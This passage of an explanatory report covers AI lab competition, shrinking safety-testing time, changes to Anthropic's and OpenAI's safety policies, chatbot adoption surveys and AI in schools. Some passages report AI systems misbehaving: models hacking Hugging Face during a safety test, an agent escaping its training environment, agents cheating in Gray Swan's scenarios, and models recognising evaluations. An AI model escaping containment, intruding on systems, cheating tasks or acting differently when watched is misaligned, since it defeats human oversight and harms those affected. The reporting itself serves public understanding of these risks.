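Leike's complaint fits the idea that competition reduced safety work, because a company short of chips has to divide them between products and safety research. Office politics may also have mattered. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after the board crisis, when the team lost Sutskever's influence. Another said it had existed from the start. If that person is right, the crisis can't be the whole explanation.

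Kahn's sources spoke anonymously, and some feared losing their shares in OpenAI. The company had made departing employees sign agreements that let it take back their shares if they criticised it. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that the company would fix it. Former employees' silence before then is therefore poor evidence that they were satisfied.

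OpenAI said it had moved the team's researchers into its wider research division. Holmes reported in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that critics saw this as a sign that the company wasn't serious about safety. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike by promising "rigorous testing" and a closer connection between safety work and the models the company was building. This approach might protect today's users better than research on a future superintelligence, but it leaves less room for work on problems that no current product has.

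OpenAI broke up another group, its AGI Readiness team, in late 2024. Rosie Campbell, a former member, testified at the Musk trial that she left because she saw no other job there that would let her focus on the work she wanted. In October 2026, three fired employees said that OpenAI had punished them for speaking out about safety, while the company said it had dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

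## Release speed, testing time and safety promises from 2024 to 2026

AI developers released models more often after 2023, and some testers had only days to examine them. OpenAI and Anthropic also changed their safety policies to let their precautions depend on what rivals did. But in autumn 2026 both companies delayed training for safety reasons and called for limits on the whole industry. In tests that December, some developers' models behaved far better than others'.

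### How often developers release models

One way to measure release speed is by the time between whole-number versions, such as GPT-4 and GPT-5. The table uses the dates developers announced their models and gives an upper limit for the newest generations.

| Developer | Earlier model | Next generation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 877 days |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | GPT-6, by November 2026 | under 16 months |
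| Google | Gemini 1.0, 6 December 2023 | Gemini 2.0, 11 December 2024 | 371 days |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 3, 18 November 2025 | 342 days |
| Google | Gemini 3 | Gemini 4, by 28 October 2026 | under a year |
| Anthropic | Claude, 14 March 2023 | Claude 2, 11 July 2023 | 119 days |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 | Claude 3, 4 March 2024 | 237 days |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 | Claude 4, 22 May 2025 | 444 days |
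| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Claude 5 models, by October 2026 | under 18 months |

By this count, only OpenAI clearly sped up. Google produced a new generation about once a year, and Anthropic's gaps grew longer until 2025.

But companies choose version numbers partly for marketing. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5 and o3. If all five count as main models, the company's average gap between releases falls from 877 days to 146.

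Anthropic sped up too if smaller releases are counted. It released an improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed 125 days later, then Claude 4 after another 87 days, Opus 4.1 after 75, Sonnet 4.5 after 55 and Opus 4.5 after 56. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 97 days after GPT-5, and GPT-5.2 29 days after that. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, reported in November 2026 that Gemini 4 Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks.

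A developer that releases models more often isn't necessarily rushing. It may be splitting one big improvement into four small ones, as iterative deployment recommends. Releases also differ in who can use them. Google, for example, at first offered Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users.

AI now speeds up the research as well. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that METR's researchers believed much of the speedup came from AI. If a year's work takes six months, a developer can release models twice as often even without a rival close behind. Testers then have half as long to find faults that take months to appear, and the public has half as long to adapt.

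Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, Anthropic released Opus 4.5 six days later, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Qi's model predicts that launches will come close together like this, but companies that each launch something every two or three months will often do so at about the same time by chance. Release dates alone therefore can't show how much of the acceleration was due to competition.

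### Days to test a model

The evidence on testing time is more direct, though most of it comes from anonymous testers. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given people only days to test its new o3 model, whereas testing of GPT-4 had lasted six months. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, some testers had less than a week. One of them said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less". The Washington Post had already reported that in 2024 OpenAI squeezed its testing of GPT-4o into a week.

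The comparison with GPT-4 may exaggerate the change, because it sets the longest time testers had with one model against the time some testers had with another. OpenAI had also learned from earlier models what to look for. But the complaints came from the testers themselves, who also said they had too few resources and were testing less thoroughly.

One complaint concerned fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a narrow set of examples. Testers can use it to find out how dangerous a model would become if someone trained it to help make biological weapons. OpenAI had promised such tests, but according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the Financial Times found that the company had run them only on older, less capable models. OpenAI also sometimes gave testers a "checkpoint", an unfinished version of a model that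 the company went on changing.

OpenAI answered that automated tests had sped up testing and that the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation is a reasonable explanation for part of the change, since a computer can put thousands of known trick questions to a model overnight. It is a less convincing explanation for faster discovery of faults that nobody has thought of yet, since testers took two months to find some of the faults in GPT-4.

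Some models also came out before, or without, the documents meant to describe their safety. TechCrunch reported in spring 2025 that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, its name for such a document, and published one about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental, much as it had said of Bard in 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. When such a document is missing, outsiders can't check a company's tests as the public starts using the model, though the company may still have run them.

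By July 2026, testers outside the companies were falling behind. Some had days instead of weeks to study a model before release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Several testers often had to share one connection with capped usage, so they couldn't run large tests in the time they had.

Testers also faced problems that haste did not cause. Larger tests need more computing power, and the best models score so highly on older tests that the results no longer distinguish between them. EquiStamp, a testing company, was asked to build a harder cybersecurity test using unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said that a single flaw could cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Models had also become better at recognising tests, which made good behaviour in a test weaker evidence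 of good behaviour elsewhere.

Former METR researcher Lawrence Chan blamed much of the problem on companies giving testers access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he told Axios. A tester who demands another month to test one model may not get access to the next.

Even a long testing period before release might now come too late. A week before the article appeared, OpenAI's models, acting without human direction during a safety test, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argued that outsiders should examine models during training, because a capable model can do harm before its release.

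### Rivals in the safety policies

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind, but it could loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces how this exception grew. From October 2024, the company could lower its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the risk and press the US government to act.

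OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It says OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

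Both clauses make each company's standard depend partly on the least careful company in the race. They show that both companies expected competition to put pressure on their safety work, but they don't prove that either has cut it.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development even if other companies continued. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if a careful company stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would no longer be able to do research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

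Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. It had hoped that clear danger thresholds would persuade governments and rivals to act, but its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed one. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company couldn't make a strong case that they were safe, but the results didn't prove that they were dangerous either. The company also said that governments had moved slowly and that some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

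Williams and Freund also write that the old promise gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

The new policy kept the safeguards that Anthropic already had. It turned many of the stronger ones into recommendations for the whole industry, and added a public list of safety goals and a report on risks every three to six months. An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations:

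- If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a "highly capable" model, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that case, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay if it has to.
- If a single rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

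The first commitment fits the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a larger lead allows more caution. The second fits Askell and colleagues' point about trust between companies. But the appendix contains no firm promise for a close race with at least one careless company, when the public would most need one. Anthropic also acknowledged that it would often lack the information to tell which situation it was in.

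A revision on 2 April stated that Anthropic might also pause in other situations, which the company called mostly a clarification. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. It also restricts fully unredacted risk reports to a group of at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance, because some of the information is highly sensitive. This version was still current on 2 December, according to Anthropic (2026).

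The July version also changed the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model now counts as highly capable if, among other conditions, Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the normal rate, probably because of AI. On 10 November, the company said in a share-sale filing that it had met this threshold because of what it expected from future models. The appendix therefore became relevant within nine months, but whether it required a delay still depended on Anthropic's rivals.

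The critics were mostly angry about trust. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* collects past statements by Anthropic employees, one of whom had told a doubter that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka said that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company responsible for breaking a promise. Sam Bowman of Anthropic replied that the company had misjudged how much governments and other companies would be doing by then.

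Williams and Freund were rather negative about the change at first but became more positive. They still thought that dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. But they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. That is fair, but it also means that the 2023 policies gave less protection than they had seemed to.

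### The calls to slow down in autumn 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the whole industry should slow down. He wrote that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about that summer, and that work on preventing its risks needed time to catch up. That month, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its most capable models after an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, escaped from the closed environment in which OpenAI was training it. The company later said the pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

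On 29 September the White House issued its Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with four layers of control over advanced AI. The accord set no limit on speed but supported outside scrutiny. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), it advocated steps similar to Anthropic's use of "embedded evaluators", independent testers who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees.

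OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the next proposal for limits. He suggested that the companies measure their models by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). A lower score means better prediction. If a model gives each correct next word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

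On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought they could fix this, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said keeping a model inside a company doesn't make it safe.

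In 2023, delaying a release kept a model from most of the people it could affect. By 2026, a developer could withhold a model from the public and still use it to build the next one, so fewer launches might not mean a slower race.

Six days later OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They argued that shared rules would keep careful companies from being left behind, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). But they didn't propose a first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty for breaking the rules. They still defended competition in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, saying that it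 drives progress and gives people choice.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also warned that it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. Such practice could make a model much better at hacking without making it any better at predicting text.

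Despite this disagreement, both companies had now published figures on the same measure. This was some progress since the proposed pause of 2023, when OpenAI kept GPT-4's training computation secret. But they still had no agreed limit and no one to enforce one.

Anthropic also slowed down on its own. On 30 November Amodei announced that it had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's security and behaviour. He said no particular incident had caused the decision. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him as calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

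Anthropic had already transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was now moving more than 100 others, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Separately, it had recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its filters against misuse weren't good enough, according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

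These sacrifices are real, and they count against the claim that a company in a race can't slow down. But the delay is short, and Anthropic chose its length and will judge whether the work is finished. Amodei proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one, while Anthropic is trying only 14. In April, Mowshowitz promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and made an important sacrifice to do so, and six weeks is a borderline case.

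Investors didn't punish the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, according to Ortutay, whereas Alphabet's fell sharply after Bard's mistake in 2023. The delay may not have caused the rise, since the shares had been trading for less than two weeks and rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in codebreaking had spread over the weekend. Still, this case gives little support to the idea that the stock market forces companies to hurry.

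Amodei calls his broader strategy a "Race to the Top". When people take a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Rivals did copy Anthropic's idea of a safety policy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic also leads others into a race to build superintelligence, and that its best practices are still far from adequate. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed lends some support to this objection.

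### Different results in the same race

Developers in the same race have had very different safety results, which suggests that competition alone does not determine how safe models are. Gray Swan, a security company, gave AI agents tasks in 25 scenarios and counted how often they cheated, publishing the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in early December 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8%.

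OpenAI's model had the best result, although the company had faced complaints about rushed testing in 2025. The results of Google's two models differed more than those of OpenAI's and xAI's models, so even the developer is a poor guide to a model's result. The differences probably depend partly on how each company trained each model and how much it cared about this fault.

A low cheating rate doesn't show that a model gives sound medical advice or treats a lonely user well. The results also don't show how these models would have behaved if their developers had faced no competition. Some of the difference may also come from models recognising the test. OpenAI reports in its system card, which Mowshowitz quotes in a separate review, that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being evaluated.

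## How quickly people took up generative AI and what they use it for

Most working-age Americans now use generative AI, and ChatGPT alone has more than a billion weekly users. Many people also come across AI in search engines, phones and office software without choosing to use it.

### The growth since 2023

In July 2023, 18% of American adults said they had used ChatGPT. That rose to 23% in early 2024, 34% in early 2025 and 44% in February 2026, according to *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026) by Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation. In 2026 Pew changed its question from whether people had "ever used" ChatGPT to whether they "ever use" it. The new wording may leave out people who tried it once and gave up, so the change probably doesn't exaggerate the growth.

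The economists Bick, Blandin and Deming run a survey that covers every kind of generative AI. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (2026), they report that 44.6% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used it in August 2024 and 61.8% did in May 2026. The share of people who use it in their private lives (54.8%) is higher than the share of workers who use it for their jobs (45%).

Growth was similar abroad. The Reuters Institute's *Gen AI and News Report 2025* (2025) covers Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of people in these countries who had ever used a tool such as ChatGPT rose from 40% to 61%, and weekly use rose from 18% to 34%.

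OpenAI's own counts are larger because they cover the whole world. ChatGPT had more than 100 million weekly users after one year, almost 350 million after two and more than 700 million by the end of July 2025, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion by the end of 2025 (Hess, 2026, *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*), but got there about seven months late. By December 2026, ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews (*ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*).

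These are counts of accounts and devices, so they overstate the number of people. Chatterji and colleagues explain that someone with two accounts is counted twice, as is someone who uses ChatGPT on a phone and a laptop without logging in.

### Why the estimates differ

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of American adults told Pew in February 2026 that they used chatbots. In the same month, Edison Research found that 52% had used an AI platform in the past week (PPC Land, *65% of Americans now use AI weekly*, 2026). Weekly users should be fewer than all users, so the surveys must differ in their questions or samples.

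Bick and colleagues found an even higher figure, 57.9%, but most of the difference from Pew's 49% comes from the ages surveyed. Unlike Bick and colleagues, Pew includes people aged 65 and over, who make up a little more than a fifth of American adults. Only 23% of them use chatbots, and without them Pew's figure would be about 56%.

In the first published results for August 2024, 39.4% of working-age Americans used generative AI, but only about 32% had used it in the past week and 10.6% had used it every day, according to Digital Scholarship's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*. Bick and colleagues have since revised that 39.4% to 44.6%, so comparing the original figure with the latest adoption rate would exaggerate growth by about five percentage points.

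Short-term jumps in survey figures may be unreliable. Edison's weekly figure rose from 52% to 65% between February and May 2026, while Bick and colleagues measured a rise of only four points. Existing users may have started using AI more often, which would raise weekly use more than total use. But Ipsos' *Generative AI use is getting more mainstream in America* reports that frequent use among people familiar with AI tools had not changed since November 2025.

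All of these samples have flaws. Bick and colleagues survey about 5,000 people at a time from a commercial online panel, not a random sample of the population. They weight the answers to match government figures, and their results for measures such as earnings and working hours come close to those of official surveys. Pew recruits its panel more carefully, but its cumulative response rate, which accounts for everyone who refused or dropped out at any stage, is only 3%.

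### What people do with chatbots

Chatterji and colleagues studied actual ChatGPT conversations, so their findings don't depend on users remembering what they did. They sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and picked one message from each. A program removed personal details, and a language model then sorted the messages by topic and purpose, using up to ten earlier messages as context. No researcher read the messages. To check the method, the team compared the model's classifications with human ones on a public collection of chatbot conversations.

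Private use grew much faster than work use. Between June 2024 and June 2025, daily messages unrelated to work rose eightfold, from 238 million to 1.9 billion, while those about work more than tripled, from 213 million to 716 million. The share of messages about work fell from 47% to 27%.

Three topics made up about 77% of conversations. Practical guidance, such as a training plan or help with a school subject, was the largest at 29%. Writing and searching for information each accounted for 24% by the end of the period. In about two-thirds of the writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or summarise a text they supplied. Tutoring and teaching made up 10% of all messages and computer programming only 4%.

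The study excludes people who said they were under 18, anyone who wasn't logged in, business and education accounts, and users who had refused to let OpenAI train on their messages. Six of its seven authors had positions at OpenAI. The topic of a message also doesn't show whether the answer was correct or whether asking left the user better off.

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that a program sorting messages by their text usually doesn't know the user's job, so it may classify a lawyer's work on a contract simply as editing. One such program put more than 15% of OpenAI's chats under editing written materials, although only 2.4% of workers have an occupation whose official task list includes that. This matters more for claims about jobs than about private life.

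Outsiders can check OpenAI's findings about how people use ChatGPT against conversations that users donate. A newer study with the same title as OpenAI's, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), sorts donated chats from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan into OpenAI's categories so readers can compare the results directly.

Surveys add what people say they use chatbots for. Gottfried and colleagues asked 5,119 American adults in February 2026:

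| Purpose | All adults | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 42% | 86% |
| Fun or entertainment | 25% | 51% |
| Creating or editing images or videos | 24% | 48% |
| Medical advice | 20% | 42% |
| Diet and fitness information | 20% | 40% |
| News | 13% | 27% |
| Emotional support or advice | 10% | 20% |
| Companionship | 4% | 8% |

In the survey, one chatbot user in five said they seek emotional support, but only 1.9% of the messages in the chat logs that Chatterji and colleagues studied concerned relationships and personal reflection. The two figures can both be right, because someone who asks for comfort once a month counts fully in the survey but adds very little to the logs. Even so, 1.9% of ChatGPT's traffic in June 2025 would be about 50 million messages a day.

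Getting news is a less common use of chatbots. Worldwide, 10% of people get news from them each week, up from 7% in 2025, though the share isn't rising in the UK or the US, according to Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* (2026).

### AI that comes switched on

People often read AI summaries without choosing to, because the summaries appear above search results, whereas they have to decide to open ChatGPT. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of American adults read such summaries, more than use chatbots, so at least 11% of adults must read them without using a chatbot. Another 10% weren't sure whether they had read one, and summaries are hard for them to avoid if they don't notice them.

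Companies also compete by adding AI to popular products, so they don't have to persuade anyone to visit a new website. Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Meta AI are the most used chatbots in the US after ChatGPT, and all three belong to companies that already had products to put them in. Their user numbers probably include some people who would never have looked for a chatbot.

How easily people can refuse built-in AI has varied by product:

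- **Search:** When Google introduced AI summaries in the US in May 2024, it offered no setting to turn them off, but people could click a "Web" filter to see only links.
- **Phones:** In January 2025 Apple began turning on its AI features by default on newer iPhones, with a setting to turn them off.
- **Messaging:** In 2025 European users of WhatsApp got a button for Meta AI that they could ignore but not remove.
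- **Office software:** By January 2025 Microsoft had added Copilot to its Office subscriptions for home users and raised the price. Existing subscribers could switch to a cheaper plan without it, but Australia's competition regulator sued that October, alleging that Microsoft had hidden this option.

Companies change these settings often. A survey of "AI use" may count together people who wanted the technology and people who couldn't easily avoid it.

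### What users think it is worth

Most people use chatbots for free, so sales figures understate what users gain. Economists call the difference between what a product is worth to its users and what they pay for it consumer surplus. They can estimate it with a choice experiment, in which people choose between keeping a product and giving it up for a sum of money. If a user wouldn't give up a free chatbot for less than $50 a month, that user's surplus is $50 a month.

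Collis and Brynjolfsson used choice experiments to estimate that generative AI was worth at least $97 billion to American consumers in 2024, according to Chatterji and colleagues. About a third of American adults, or roughly 90 million people, had used a chatbot by August 2024, so the estimate comes to around $90 a month for each of them.

Any fair account of early release has to include this large benefit. But the method measures what people want, which isn't always what is good for them. A pupil may highly value a tool that does their homework, and a user who never notices a false answer won't value the tool any less for it. The estimate also leaves out harm to other people, such as scam victims.

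Users' reports are mostly positive. Gottfried and colleagues found that 61% of chatbot users think chatbots help their productivity and 58% think they help them stay informed. About one in ten see harm in each case. On creativity, 43% see a benefit and 22% see harm. Few think chatbots affect their happiness much either way.

### Asking a chatbot for medical advice

People can feel well informed and still be wrong, so a trial with known answers is better evidence. Bean, Payne and colleagues ran such a trial with 1,298 British adults for *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

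Each participant had to decide what to do in up to two scenarios and name the conditions they had considered. Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, which was worse than the group that had no model. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, while people using them did so in less than 44.2%, about the same as the group that had no model.

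Much of the information was lost between users and models. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the user's first message left out important details. The models' replies still included a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but users often didn't pick it out from the wrong suggestions. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one got advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

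The trial's participants were paid £2.25 to act out a written scenario. A person with a real headache may describe it better, or may panic and describe it worse. Bean and colleagues collected the data between August and October 2024, and today's models are much stronger. A newer model might ask better questions, but only another trial with real users could show how much that helps.

The result also matters for safety testing, because neither the models' scores on medical exam questions nor tests in which another language model played the patient predicted how well people would do when using the models. Collecting data from real people took Bean and colleagues nearly eight weeks, while some people testing OpenAI's o3 in 2025 had less than a week.

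### Who uses AI less

ChatGPT use varies most by age. In 2023, 33% of Americans under 30 had used it, compared with 4% of those aged 65 and over. By 2026 the figures were 61% and 19%. Use has grown proportionally faster among the older group, but the gap between the two groups widened from 29 percentage points in 2023 to 48 in 2025, then narrowed to 42 in 2026. People aged 30 to 49 have nearly caught up with the youngest adults.

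The gap between men and women in chatbot use has almost closed. Gottfried and colleagues found that 50% of men and 47% of women use chatbots, while in 2024 men were 11 points ahead. Men still use them more often, with 27% using them every day compared with 20% of women. Chatterji and colleagues found a similar change worldwide using first names, which are a rough guide to gender. About 80% of ChatGPT's active users had typically male names in its first months, but only 48% did by June 2025.

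Americans with higher incomes are still more likely to use chatbots (66%) than those with lower incomes (41%). One in five lower-income adults had never heard of chatbots, compared with one in 25 higher-income adults.

By May 2025, ChatGPT use was growing over four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the richest, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. But the gap in use can still widen if poorer countries start from a much lower base. If use triples from 1% to 3% in one country and rises by a fifth from 30% to 36% in another, the gap grows from 29 to 33 percentage points.

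Many people who don't use chatbots have chosen not to. In the Pew survey, 60% of non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason, 54% cited privacy and 45% cited distrust of the answers. Only 29% said not knowing how to use a chatbot was a major reason. About two-thirds thought they were unlikely to start using one within a year.

### Concern and enthusiasm

Americans became more worried about AI soon after ChatGPT appeared. In December 2022, Pew found that 38% were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life, and 15% were more excited than concerned. By August 2023, 52% were more concerned and 10% more excited. The figures were almost the same in June 2025, although many more people were using AI by then.

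Adults under 30, the most frequent users, are more pessimistic than adults overall about AI's effect on society. Gottfried and colleagues found that 48% of them expect AI to harm society over the next 20 years and only 14% expect it to do good, compared with 40% and 16% of all adults. People are less pessimistic about AI's effect on their own lives, with 31% expecting harm and 23% expecting benefit.

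Opinion is more mixed worldwide. *Stanford AI Index 2026, LLM-assisted survey analysis, and AI adoption* (2026) reports that 59% of people surveyed feel optimistic about AI's benefits and 52% say AI products make them nervous. The two figures add up to more than 100%, so some people must feel both.

In February 2026, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right and 2% thought it was too slow. Women were more likely than men to say it was too fast (68% against 58%), but the share hardly varied by age. In summer 2025, 79% wanted developers to pass independent safety tests before releasing powerful new models, according to Verasight's *How AI use is spreading while trust trails*. Support might have been lower if respondents had been told that such tests could delay products they like.

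## Effects on schools and learning

ChatGPT reached schools in the middle of the 2022–23 school year, without warning and with no version made for pupils. Pupils who let a chatbot do their homework tend to get better homework marks but worse exam marks. Chatbots designed for teaching have had mixed results.

### New York's ban

In January 2023 New York City's public schools, the largest school system in the US, blocked ChatGPT on their networks and devices. Jenna Lyle, a spokesperson, said the tool gave quick answers but "does not build critical-thinking and problem-solving skills", according to Fox News' *New York City Public Schools chancellor reverses ChatGPT restrictions*. Los Angeles and other large districts also blocked it, Education Week (2023) reported.

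The ban was weaker than it sounded. Schools could ask for access, as they could for YouTube and Netflix, which were on the same list of restricted sites. Pupils could still use ChatGPT on their phones or at home, where they do their homework.

The city's schools chancellor, David Banks, reversed the policy on 18 May. In *ChatGPT Caught NYC Schools Off Guard*, Banks (2023) wrote that the initial caution had been justified but that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked how AI could help pupils and teachers. He promised teachers a toolkit, examples of successful use and a place to share what they learned. The reversal came more than five months after ChatGPT's release, near the end of the school year.

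### Software that detects AI writing

Teachers also turned to detectors, programs that estimate whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, tested seven of them on human-written essays. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged as AI-written 61% of 91 essays for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, compared with 5% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders.

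Many detectors treat predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to use a narrower range of words. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT give the TOEFL essays a more native-sounding vocabulary, false alarms fell to 12%. Both honest and dishonest students could therefore avoid suspicion by using AI to reword their essays. The detection rate for college application essays that ChatGPT had written fell from 100% to 13% after it was asked to make them more literary. The samples were small, however, and most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, which was already four years old.

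Detectors have improved a lot since then. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the June 2026 versions of three popular detectors. They missed at most 0.7% of plain AI text, according to The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*. Pangram and GPTZero raised no false alarms on 495 passages by human authors, while Originality.ai flagged 19. But when AI imitated a particular author's style, Pangram and GPTZero missed about 10% of the passages.

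Those human passages came from blogs, fiction and scientific writing, so the test provides little evidence about pupils writing in a second language. HEPI, a British higher education think tank, warns in *AI detectors and the fairness gap* that false alarms still vary widely between tools and are most common for students who learned English later. Pangram reports no false alarms on the TOEFL essays that Liang and colleagues used, according to GradPilot's *AI detector false positive rates compared*, but Pangram was testing its own product.

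Even a very low error rate can hurt many people. If a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of honest essays, a university that checks 20,000 of them will wrongly flag 100. A flag may be a good reason to talk to a student, but it is poor proof of cheating.

### Cheating in surveys and in practice

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) reports that large surveys found little or no change in cheating reported by high-school students after ChatGPT's release. Other surveys, which used methods that make it easier to admit to cheating, found that 20% to 34% of college students had used AI to cheat. These latter surveys don't show whether a student did so once or every week.

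Students' answers about their own cheating are weak evidence. Students may not want to admit to it, and they disagree about what counts. For example, they may differ on whether having a chatbot outline an essay is cheating or ordinary help. The total could also stay steady while the method changes, if students who used to copy from friends now copy from a chatbot.

Rismanchian and colleagues studied what students did, using ten years of records from ALEKS, an online maths program with more than four million users a year. They compared word problems with graph problems. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. Graph problems are much harder to outsource because the student has to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen.

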